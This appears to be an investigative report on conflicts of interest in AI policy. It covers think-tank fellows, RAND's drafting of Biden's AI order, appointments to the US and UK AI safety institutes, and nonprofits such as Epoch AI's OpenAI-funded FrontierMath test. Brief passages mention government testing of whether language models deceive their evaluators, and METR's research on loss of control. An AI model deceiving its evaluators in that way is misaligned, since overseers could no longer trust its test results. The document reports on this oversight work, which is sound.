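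The Examiner also noted that Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration, in a 2025 letter, to keep them. Anthropic was a few months old when Buchanan joined the White House. A company's support for a policy years later is poor evidence that its investor was behind the policy.

Federal ethics law applies to people on loan to agencies, so a Horizon employee at the Commerce Department would have to stay out of a decision about Horizon's finances. The law does not cover the financial interests of Horizon's donors, so a donor's shares in Anthropic would not require recusal.

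These loans are hard to count from outside government because agencies do not have to report them to the federal personnel office. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed this out in a July 2024 letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He noted that agencies had met every early deadline in Biden's order but had hired only 150 people into AI roles, and he suspected that borrowed staff had done the rest of the work. They may have, but agencies could also have moved existing staff onto AI work, as Cruz acknowledged.

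In the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, Cruz accused "Big Tech companies" of funding officials' pay. The donors it named were two individuals, Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Both made their money in technology and had invested in AI, but neither was acting for Facebook or Google.

### RAND's grants and the executive order

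Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023 for Matheny, who by then ran RAND, to spend at his discretion. He divided it among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for research on China, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Cruz put Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND that year at $16 million, which would make an earlier gift in April $5.5 million. Open Philanthropy later gave another $2.5 million, also at Matheny's discretion, for the training programme and the research fund, bringing the total for the three gifts to $18.5 million.

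Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its fourth section required companies building the most powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report that too. Politico found that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for this section.

Cruz went further in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Six weeks before the order, Jeff Alstott, who directed a RAND centre on technology and security, had made six policy recommendations to a Senate subcommittee. According to Cruz, all six ended up in the order. The testimony was public, so RAND had not hidden what it wanted, but most people did not know that it was also helping to write the order.

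The October gift probably came too late to pay for much of the drafting, but the April one could have supported it.

Cruz's letter is partisan and contains some mistakes. It called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has never been, and described Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee nine months after he had stepped down. But the letter also identified a tie that deserves more attention than it got. Matheny sat on the board of Horizon, which placed fellows at think tanks including RAND, so he was helping to run a charity that could supply his own organisation with staff at no cost. Fellows choose which hosts to pursue, which limits how far any director could steer them to RAND.

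Critics mostly overlooked a closer link to Anthropic than Moskovitz's investment. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the $10.5 million October gift while he was a director of Anthropic. Matheny, who would decide how to spend the money, also had duties to Anthropic as one of the trustees with a say in who sat on its board.

Anyone judging the gift would have wanted to know about this overlap. It doesn't show that either man did anything for Anthropic, and a centre for China studies would be an odd way to help the company. Open Philanthropy's internal procedure was meant to catch such overlaps, but the public cannot tell how Open Philanthropy handled this one.

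### The replies

Horizon mainly replied that it does not direct anyone. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions, that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off". Horizon's fundraising policy rules out money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Anyone can apply, and the current process includes written questions, interviews, references and a paid work test. Zwetsloot also said some fellows from AI companies had become quite critical of their former employers.

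His examples of fellows' work included checking AI tools for fairness, studying technology infrastructure in Africa, and helping to run a programme that gave out free COVID tests. He chose the examples, so they may not be representative, but they are some evidence that the fellowship was not meant to fill Washington with people who talk about human extinction.

A funder does not need to give instructions if the people it pays for already agree with it. The Examiner made this point while conceding that ties to CSET did not mean donors had dictated anyone's opinions. Horizon decides who gets a fellowship, and its founders came from organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Fellows also have to think about their next job, which in AI policy may well be at a think tank with the same funder. In Thompson's terms, the hope of getting such a job is a secondary interest, and it remains even if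 nobody at Horizon ever mentions policy.

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, responded that RAND exists to research important topics and share its findings, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND also described its contribution as initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. An AI researcher objected to this role, telling Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions instead of helping the White House with its own ideas, a remark that Liberty Nation repeated.

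Criticising RAND for proposing policies seems unfair, since think tanks do this all the time and governments use them to get ideas from outside. The better complaint is that RAND's reputation for neutrality gave its proposals extra weight, while most readers of the order did not know that RAND or its funder was involved.

Open Philanthropy said it made the gifts because policymakers needed better information and because of Matheny's record in the White House, at an intelligence research agency and at CSET, where Open Philanthropy had funded most of his work.

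The best argument for these programmes is the scarcity of expertise. Fewer than 1% of people who finish a doctorate in AI go into government, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review for donors. It also quotes Cruz himself as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Little had changed by October, when Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, found that apparently no member of the House employed anyone in their own office to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. Many offices have had to choose between having a specialist paid by someone else and having none.

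### Other people's fellows

Outside money for government advisers is much older than Horizon, and some of it comes from people with more to gain.

*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, had indirectly paid the salary of the chief of staff of the White House science office and had similar arrangements for other staff there. Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies and, like Moskovitz, had put money into Anthropic's first funding round. In December 2023 Politico also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported a group of AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed in Congress.

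Scientific societies and ordinary foundations also fund fellows in Washington, with less at stake. The American Physical Society's Congressional Science Fellowship offers physicists $88,992 and an allowance for a year in a congressional office of their choice. The American Political Science Association says it hosts fellows whose sponsors include the Asia Foundation and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

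| Programme | Main known source of money | Payer's stake in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Good Ventures, and donors who give through other charities | Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic |
| Schmidt Futures at the White House | Eric Schmidt | Large investments in AI companies |
| AAAS's 2023 group of AI fellows | AAAS, with support from five technology companies | The companies build AI or sell the chips for it |
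| American Physical Society | The society | None known |
| American Political Science Association | Various foundations | None known |

The AAAS fellowship is the most useful comparison, because the companies that funded it would have had to obey the laws that the fellows' hosts were writing. If Horizon's funding is a reason for concern, theirs is a greater one. The comparison does not clear Horizon, but it suggests that Congress should ask every outside-funded fellow the same questions.

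The programmes are also less separate than the table implies, because Horizon gave money to some of those that defenders cite as ordinary. Cause IQ lists Horizon grants of $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. TechCongress runs a fellowship much like Horizon's, in which technologists report directly to a senior staffer in the office they join (TechCongress, 2026).

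### Whether the money changed the advice

No published study compares the advice of Horizon fellows with that of other fellows, so the evidence is thin. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret, as the debate over licensing AI shows. OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly asked the Senate for licences in May 2023, while the AI researcher Deborah Raji was among the critics of the idea in coverage of Politico's story, including in The New American. A fellow who favoured licensing might have agreed with Open Philanthropy, OpenAI or Blumenthal.

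The case is better documented for RAND. In April 2023 Muehlhauser, the funder's grantmaker, published twelve tentative ideas for American AI policy, including licences for large computing clusters and for developing the most advanced models. Biden's order moved towards this by requiring companies to report on both, but it stopped well short by not requiring a licence for either.

RAND's researchers may have reached their views independently of any grant. Some have said openly that they care about effective altruism. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, wrote in a profile quoted by VentureBeat that he was "excited about almost anything EA-related". VentureBeat also described Alstott and Matheny as strongly connected to the movement, though the evidence it gave was for Nevo. RAND's output was also broader than the critics implied. Cruz's letter complained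 about a RAND paper on misinformation, a present harm rather than the distant danger that Open Philanthropy supposedly wanted people to focus on.

Support for reporting rules has since spread well beyond this network. In June 2026 Moran, a Republican whom President Trump had endorsed, introduced a bill that would require leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. The bill makes the idea look less like a concern particular to one foundation, though it doesn't show what independent experts would have told Biden in 2023.

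RAND probably influenced the order, since it supplied text and the order matched its recommendations. Nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy's money changed what RAND recommended. The additional $16 million in one year more likely let RAND have more people studying AI risk, and therefore more people available when the White House asked for advice. Researchers at RAND with other priorities, such as discrimination by algorithms, had no equally generous funder.

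The order did not last. Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

The Washington Examiner looked critically at the government's own records of Buchanan's loan and reported no breach of ethics rules. Buchanan said that he had "scrupulously complied" with them and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had hired AI experts under the same Act. The article described Cruz's letters almost two years after he sent them but mentioned no findings from his inquiry, and his office did not respond to the newspaper's questions. An ethics body would be unlikely to find that the fellows had breached the rules merely because of who funded Horizon, since the rules do not cover a funder's investments or opinions.

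### Horizon in 2026

The programme has grown a lot since Politico wrote about it. In a job advert from early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and that another 35 would join during the year, its largest group so far. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for 2027. Base pay is now $130,000 for most fellows and at least $190,000 for a new senior grade, whose members may lead teams and advise senior officials. The host organisation still directs and supervises all of the fellows' work. Horizon has also started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place experienced people in executive branch offices quickly.

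Horizon's connections now include the Trump administration. Cause IQ listed Michael Kratsios as a Horizon board member in 2024, and in September 2025 he testified to the U.S. Senate as director of the White House science office (*Senate Hearing 119-284*). This makes it harder to describe Horizon as a Democratic project. It also means that an official who helped to run Horizon now leads an office that could host its fellows.

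Horizon does not accept government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, but much of its funding is hard to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Combined with Cause IQ's figures, this suggests about 40% came from Good Ventures and nearly 60% through charities that manage donor-advised funds, which can hide the donor. The largest gift in 2024 was $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, with the stated purpose "HEALTH".

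The ban on corporate money would not stop an Anthropic employee from donating shares to Horizon through one of these funds. Horizon might know who the donor was, but the senator whose aide was funded by the gift almost certainly would not. Horizon could fix much of this by giving every host office a list of its large donors and asking those donors whether they own a stake in an AI company.

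## Appointments to government AI safety institutes

The United States and Britain each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test AI models. Both recruited from the small network of laboratories, charities and investors that had produced the companies they were to test. Britain made its institute's first chair sell most of his AI holdings and eventually published an account of the process. The United States has published very little about the interests of its institute's officials, and in 2026 it removed a director who had reportedly given up his shares to take the job.

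### Paul Christiano's appointment

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism could "compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity", according to Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the dispute, who may not have worked at NIST, so it is uncertain how many staff threatened to resign.

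Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, went ahead with Christiano's appointment in April. She said that the institute needed "the top talent our nation has to offer", but talent doesn't settle the reported worry about his impartiality. Her choice of colleagues for him addressed that worry better. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists four other senior appointees, including Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who had written critically about the power of wealthy philanthropists.

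Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and, until April 2024, had helped oversee Anthropic as a trustee. The institute would examine both companies. He had once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After leaving OpenAI he founded the Alignment Research Center, which took grants from Open Philanthropy. Its evaluators tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

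As a trustee, Christiano could not own Anthropic shares. It is not publicly known whether he still had a stake in OpenAI. If he did, taking part in a decision that directly affected its value would have been a crime unless the government had given him a waiver.

His other ties were not financial, and the rules on those leave more to judgement. The federal regulation on impartiality covers organisations that an official served in the past year, which probably included Anthropic until April 2025. The institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude that autumn. NIST's ethics lawyers could have kept Christiano out of that test, or let him take part because they thought his knowledge mattered more than appearing independent. If he signed an ethics agreement, it isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what they decided.

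The reported objections to NIST hiring Christiano focused mainly on his beliefs. Federal ethics rules do not cover beliefs, although they can cover a close friendship. A demand that he stay out of decisions about Anthropic would have been easier to defend than a demand that NIST not hire him.

Christiano has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. An official who expects to work in the industry again has a reason to avoid antagonising it, although Christiano's critical statement on joining the board does not suggest he was eager to please.

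### The American centre in 2025 and 2026

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That June the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it still mainly tests advanced models.

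In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as director. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department picked someone else. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, says he started work on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Both accounts could be true, since new employees often spend their first week onboarding.

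The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned that Burns had worked at Anthropic, and that some senior White House figures had not known beforehand that he had been selected. Anthropic had recently refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. Ball was not neutral, as he was angry on Burns's behalf, but nobody appears to have contradicted him about the stock.

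If Ball is right, Burns had dealt with his financial interest as completely as he could. His recent job was still a problem because, for up to a year, he would have had to stay out of most tests of Anthropic's models unless the department decided it needed him. The government was then trying to assess the security risks of Mythos, a new Anthropic model with dangerous hacking abilities. A director who couldn't work on Mythos would have missed some of the centre's most urgent work, which would have been a legitimate reason to choose another candidate.

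It probably wasn't the main reason for his removal, though. The department knew Burns had worked at Anthropic when it chose him, and its ethics lawyers could have raised the problem before he gave up his stock. His removal within days, during a feud between Anthropic and the White House, looks more like distrust of the company than an application of the ethics rules. Neither account mentions effective altruism.

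His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and had no reported tie to an AI company or to effective altruism. He resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became the centre's acting head as well, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

White House officials have meanwhile taken more control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited two of them to help manage it around the time of Burns's removal. One was Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, whose seat on Horizon's board in 2024 has not prevented his involvement with the centre. Under a plan in October, three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and the National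 Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross.

Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and attention. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Even an official with no shares or friends in AI can shade a finding to please a superior, and this is harder to detect when the finding is unpublished.

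### Ian Hogarth's shares

Britain's institute began in June 2023 as a government taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. His known ties to the field were mainly financial. He held shares in Anthropic, the image-generation company Stability AI, and two smaller companies, Conjecture and Lakera, all within the taskforce's scope. He also owned part of Faculty, an AI company that officials judged to be outside it.

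DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out what he agreed to do:

1. He would not hold investments directly related to the institute's work. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and those in Faculty too. For Stability AI he made an unspecified arrangement under which he will make no personal gain.
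2. He would stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest.
3. He would not pass on non-public information from the job to his outside interests.

Shares in private companies can take months to sell, and a chair who announces a large government programme in the meantime could make them more valuable. The department therefore fixed the sale price of Hogarth's shares at their value on the date he started. If a holding was worth £100,000 that June and £150,000 when he sold it, he would receive £100,000, so he had nothing to gain from delaying the sale or from any decision that helped the companies.

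The buyer would, however, get the other £50,000, and the declaration doesn't identify the buyers or give the dates of sale. A sale to a friend at an old price would effectively be a gift. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the department could have ruled it out by adding a sentence about the buyers.

Hogarth also remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. An American official would have found it harder to hold both jobs, because federal law would have treated Plural's financial interests like the official's own. Britain's arrangement depended more on trust, since outsiders cannot check whether someone in both roles shares government secrets with business partners.

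Hogarth's declaration of interests took 16 months to be published, appearing in October 2024. In September 2023 Baroness Stowell, who chaired a House of Lords committee, had asked the department how it was handling his interests. The department's top civil servant, Munby (2023), replied that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, but that it was "commercially sensitive" and would stay private. Some secrecy was reasonable while Hogarth was still negotiating sales of private shares, but the companies could have been named much sooner. Until the declaration appeared, readers of the institute's views on Anthropic had no official way of knowing that Hogarth, the institute's chair, had been a shareholder.

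### Later British advisers

Matt Clifford, an investor, joined the institute's advisory board in November 2023 and became its vice-chair. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists about 40 direct investments and his post as head of Entrepreneur First, a venture capital company. It also records that a member of his family was a research scholar at GovAI and had worked temporarily in the department. British appointees have to declare non-financial interests and the interests of close relatives, so this tie became public through his declaration.

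Clifford faced his strictest conditions in a later post, as the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. He could not make new investments in AI companies or take part in public purchasing decisions, and he had to stay out of any discussion where a non-financial interest suggested "a danger of bias". This last condition comes closer to covering friendship and loyalty than most of the American rules do.

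DSIT knew more about Clifford's interests than it told the public. It published his declaration only on the day it answered a freedom of information request about it. The investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* then reported that the public version omitted several AI interests, including a role in an investment fund run by the advisory firm Hakluyt. The department replied that Clifford had declared everything relevant to it. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported that a further request produced a list of his interests in almost 500 technology firms. On this evidence, Clifford complied with the rules, and the department decided how much of what he declared to publish.

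In September 2026 Clifford took a job managing Anthropic's international affairs. He planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research, much of it involving AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest", and within about a week he resigned as ARIA's chair. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* reported that he agreed, at the government's request, to stay until 6 November, with safeguards. ARIA also licensed technology from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

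His seat on the AI institute's advisory board matters more here, but less is known about it. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed him as the board's vice-chair in January. It is unclear when he gave up the seat, or whether he was already talking to Anthropic by then. The institute tests Anthropic's models, so Onwurah's committee could usefully ask about his seat there as well as about ARIA.

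Jade Leung has the closest career ties to effective altruism's network of any senior British official in this field. She spent almost three years as head of research and partnerships at GovAI, then joined OpenAI in 2021 and rose to be its governance lead, according to UKTN (2025). She moved to the government in October 2023, became the institute's chief technology officer, and advised the prime minister on AI from August 2025. In September 2026 she gave up those full-time roles for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, as Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced. (The institute had swapped "Safety" for "Security" in its name the year before.)

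Leung does not appear to have a published declaration of interests. The registers described by DSIT (2024) cover members of boards and committees and people whom ministers appoint directly. They would not normally include a chief technology officer on the staff, and they disclose more about part-time advisers than about the full-time staff who run the tests. Leung may have declared everything to the department, and her career is publicly known, but outsiders can't tell whether she kept any stake in OpenAI or stayed out of tests of its models when she first arrived.

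The people who now run the institute come from government. Henry de Zoete, its director since August, is a long-standing government adviser who helped set it up, and Nate Burnikell, its strategy chief, has spent a decade in various departments. The interim director before them came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and has returned there (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). None of the three has a reported tie to effective altruism. De Zoete once took a start-up through Y Combinator while Sam Altman ran it, but hundreds of other founders did too, so the link is too common to count as a tie to OpenAI.

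### How much each government revealed

| Official | Financial interests | Non-financial interests | What the rules required | What the government published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano (US) | Not public | Past roles at OpenAI and Anthropic; once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive | No part in decisions affecting his finances; probably a year away from Anthropic's cases unless authorised | His appointment |
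| Collin Burns (US) | Anthropic stock, reportedly given up | Recent job at Anthropic | The same | Thanks for his willingness to serve |
| Chris Fall (US) | None reported | None reported | The same | His appointment |
| Ian Hogarth (UK) | Shares in five AI companies; partner at Plural | Spouse runs a carbon-removal start-up | Declare interests and follow an agreed plan for each | A summary, after 16 months |
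| Matt Clifford (UK) | Hundreds of technology holdings | Relative at GovAI | Declare interests; later, stay out of matters they could bias | A partial list, then a fuller one on request |
| Jade Leung (UK) | Not public | Past jobs at GovAI and OpenAI | Follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy | Her career history |

Britain has disclosed more than the United States, but mostly about appointees who were investors. Neither government has published enough for an outsider to judge how it handled the ties of Christiano and Leung, who had worked in AI safety laboratories and charities. The American rules may well have worked as intended in Christiano's case, but an outsider cannot tell whether an official followed them or ignored them.

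### Scarce expertise and a narrow pool

Raimondo's appeal to talent is persuasive for technical posts. In 2024 few people had tested whether a language model could deceive its evaluators or help someone build a weapon, and most of them had worked at a leading AI company or for a charity that Open Philanthropy funded. A government that refused to hire any of them would have depended on the companies to explain their own models, which is a worse threat to honest testing than most of the ties in the table.

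The argument is much weaker for chairs and directors. They need to recruit well, resist pressure and know when a specialist is bluffing, which people can learn in many places. Hogarth's background as an investor was useful but not essential. Britain has since appointed directors from the civil service and intelligence, while leaving technical leadership to people like Leung.

Critics of the movement can reply, with some justification, that it is partly responsible for the shortage of qualified candidates without ties to it. If one grantmaker pays for most of the training in a field, most of the trained people will have taken its money. Selling shares and sitting out decisions can protect a test from one official's interests, but not from assumptions that the whole team shares. Testers who learned about AI from the same few groups may all look hard for the same dangers and miss others.

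But excluding those people wouldn't train anyone to replace them. Hiring specialists in security, medicine and measurement alongside them would, although it takes money. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent director since July. The White House has also made it harder for the centre to recruit. Burns reportedly sold a fortune in shares to work there and was out of the job within days, and the next researcher considering a similar sale will know that.

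A sensible rule would treat ties differently depending on what people can do about them. Nobody who tests AI models for a government should own part of the companies that make them, and Britain's fixed-price sale shows that even awkward private holdings need not prevent an appointment. Past jobs are easier to manage. An engineer who stays out of tests of a former employer's models for a year can still test several other companies' models, but a director who does the same misses a large part of the job, so directors should ideally have left the industry longer ago. Either government could also publish a list of which officials are staying out of which companies' tests. This would have answered most of the questions about Christiano without disclosing anyone's personal finances.

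## Safety nonprofits with business ties to AI companies

Nonprofits, like governments, test AI models from outside the companies. They also write benchmarks on which companies publicize their scores, and advise legislators on regulation. Three of these nonprofits have money or staff from effective altruism's network and have had dealings with the AI industry that could have influenced their work.

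| Organisation | Tie to effective altruism's network | Tie to the industry | When the public learned of the industry tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022 | OpenAI paid for its maths test and owned the problems | Funding in December 2024, ownership and access in January 2025 |
| Center for AI Safety | About $10 million from Open Philanthropy by 2024 | Its director held a stake in Gray Swan, which sells AI safety tools | July 2024 |
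| METR | Some shared donors, and staff from groups that Open Philanthropy funded | Free access and computing from the companies it assesses | METR states it on its website and in reports |

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath test

Epoch AI studies trends in AI, such as how quickly models improve. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Such a test is informative only if models have not already seen the answers, and press coverage stressed that Epoch was keeping the problems unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

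On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, a record. OpenAI's role in funding the test became public only after that, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. An updated version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" but did not mention that OpenAI had most of the answers.

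Epoch explained the contract a month later, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- It received the solutions to all but 50. For those 50, which Epoch was still finalising, it would get only the questions.
- Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.
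- Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

OpenAI had also agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. In the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the LessWrong post that made the issue public, several readers pointed out that OpenAI could still benefit from the problems without training on them. A company can build many small experimental models, run each of them on the test and keep the designs that score best. This tunes its product to the test without training any model on the answers, and competitors without the problems can't do the same. The post's author had heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which would be a use of this kind. That is thin evidence, and nobody has shown that such use inflated o3's score.

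The 50 held-back problems should have settled the matter, but they were not ready. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, wrote as if the set already existed. Epoch's lead mathematician said that the set was still in development and that, although he personally believed the 25% score, Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. When OpenAI announced the score, it had tested its own model on problems whose answers it had.

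Epoch had the mathematicians sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems or put them into online editing tools. Many of them took these precautions without knowing that an AI company owned the problems. Epoch told some of them that an AI laboratory was paying, but didn't say which one.

Besiroglu apologised, writing that the mathematicians "deserved to know who might have access to their work". He said the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. But Epoch later said the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are consistent if the contract barred Epoch only from naming the company and describing its access. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor the most important fact, that an AI company was the sponsor,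 before they started, and OpenAI was not to blame for Epoch's failure to do so.

One reader asked why this mattered, since OpenAI had plenty of other hard problems to train on. Others replied that good tests are much scarcer than training data, and that researchers use them to decide which ideas to pursue. Some contributors may have thought they were building an early warning of dangerous systems, and would not have knowingly helped OpenAI improve its models. Disclosure would have been useful because they could still have declined to take part.

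Nobody has published the price of OpenAI's contract with Epoch. A commenter used Epoch's job adverts to estimate the cost at between $400,000 and $2 million, but assumed about 1,000 problems when the contract covered 300. Even the top of that range is less than half of the $4.1 million that Open Philanthropy gave Epoch in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have restricted what Epoch could tell people, but OpenAI did, and Epoch agreed to the restriction.

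Epoch's ties to AI safety may have made the omission worse. One critic said that a group apparently focused on extinction risk had let people think the test was meant to measure danger. Readers worried about extinction risk may have asked Epoch fewer questions than they would have asked a commercial testing firm.

Epoch then promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to announce such deals publicly. It accepted another OpenAI commission on those terms, this time for even harder problems. When readers asked about a separate test Epoch was developing, an employee guessed that Epoch would keep it private but did not commit Epoch to doing so.

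Epoch AI now publishes every donation of $70,000 or more, including nine from Coefficient Giving that total about $47.8 million. Nearly half of that money arrived in October 2026. Epoch's promise to announce contracts is the more valuable reform, because the FrontierMath deal was a contract for work and would not have appeared in a list of donations.

### Gray Swan and California's AI safety bill

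The Center for AI Safety does research and, through a separate lobbying arm, campaigns for regulation. In 2024 the lobbying arm helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. It was also one of the bill's three official co-sponsors. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (5 June 2024) identified the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as one of the bill's chief backers.

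Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, which develops tools for finding risks in AI models. The company launched publicly on 16 July. Three days later, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that he could have a significant conflict of interest, because Gray Swan's tools seemed well suited to producing the audit data that the bill would require. If the bill had become law, AI companies might have had to buy such tools.

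Gray Swan replied that it was not, and would not become, "an AI compliance auditing company", and that its business did not depend on the bill. But a company that makes safety tools would probably sell more of them if the law required its customers to show that their models were safe, even if it did not carry out the official audits itself.

Hendrycks announced that he would give up his whole stake in Gray Swan, to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict, and continue as an unpaid adviser (Fortune, 2024). Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, an account of the campaign by a supporter of the bill, valued the shares at about $20 million and blamed "trolls" for the accusation. That figure is uncertain because Gray Swan was a private company that had barely launched. But the stake could have made him rich, and he gave it up while the bill was still before the legislature.

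The accusation was fair, even if some of the people who made it wanted to defeat the bill. Legislators expect a bill's sponsor to be biased in its favour, but not to own a company that might profit from it. They would reasonably want to know about such a company before deciding how much to rely on the sponsor's advice about what the bill should require. It is not publicly known whether Hendrycks had told Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, about Gray Swan before the company launched. By then Hendrycks had been promoting the bill in the press for at least six weeks.

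Hendrycks was arguing for a state law as a private citizen, so he probably had no legal duty to disclose his stake. That makes his divestment more impressive, although it came only after the press coverage. Advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments likewise turned down conflicts of interest more often when they knew that others would see them.

Some opponents of the bill also had money at stake. Marc Andreessen, a billionaire technology investor, fought it hard, and his financial interest in the outcome may well have been larger than Hendrycks's. Nobody expected him to sell his investments before opposing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

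Hendrycks had also been safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI since 2023, for a salary of $1 and no shares, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). His divestment did not affect this role. He had almost no financial interest in xAI, but he may still have felt some loyalty to a company that competed with others the bill would have regulated. The role was public, and Semafor mentioned it in the same article that described him as a backer of the bill.

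Hendrycks's link to effective altruism is weaker than critics suggested. Friedman, who wrote the Pirate Wires article, called the center "closely associated" with the movement and cited about $10 million in grants from Open Philanthropy. The grants tie the organisation to the movement, but they don't show what its director believes. He has since publicly criticised ideas common in the movement. AI Frontiers, the center's magazine, has published the essay by Williams and one by Hendrycks, *Suicidal Compassion*, which warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. Utilitarianism and effective altruism are different, but many people hold both views, and someone who wanted to stay on good terms with the movement would be unlikely to have chosen that title.

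### METR's rules on money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their systems. It began as a team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

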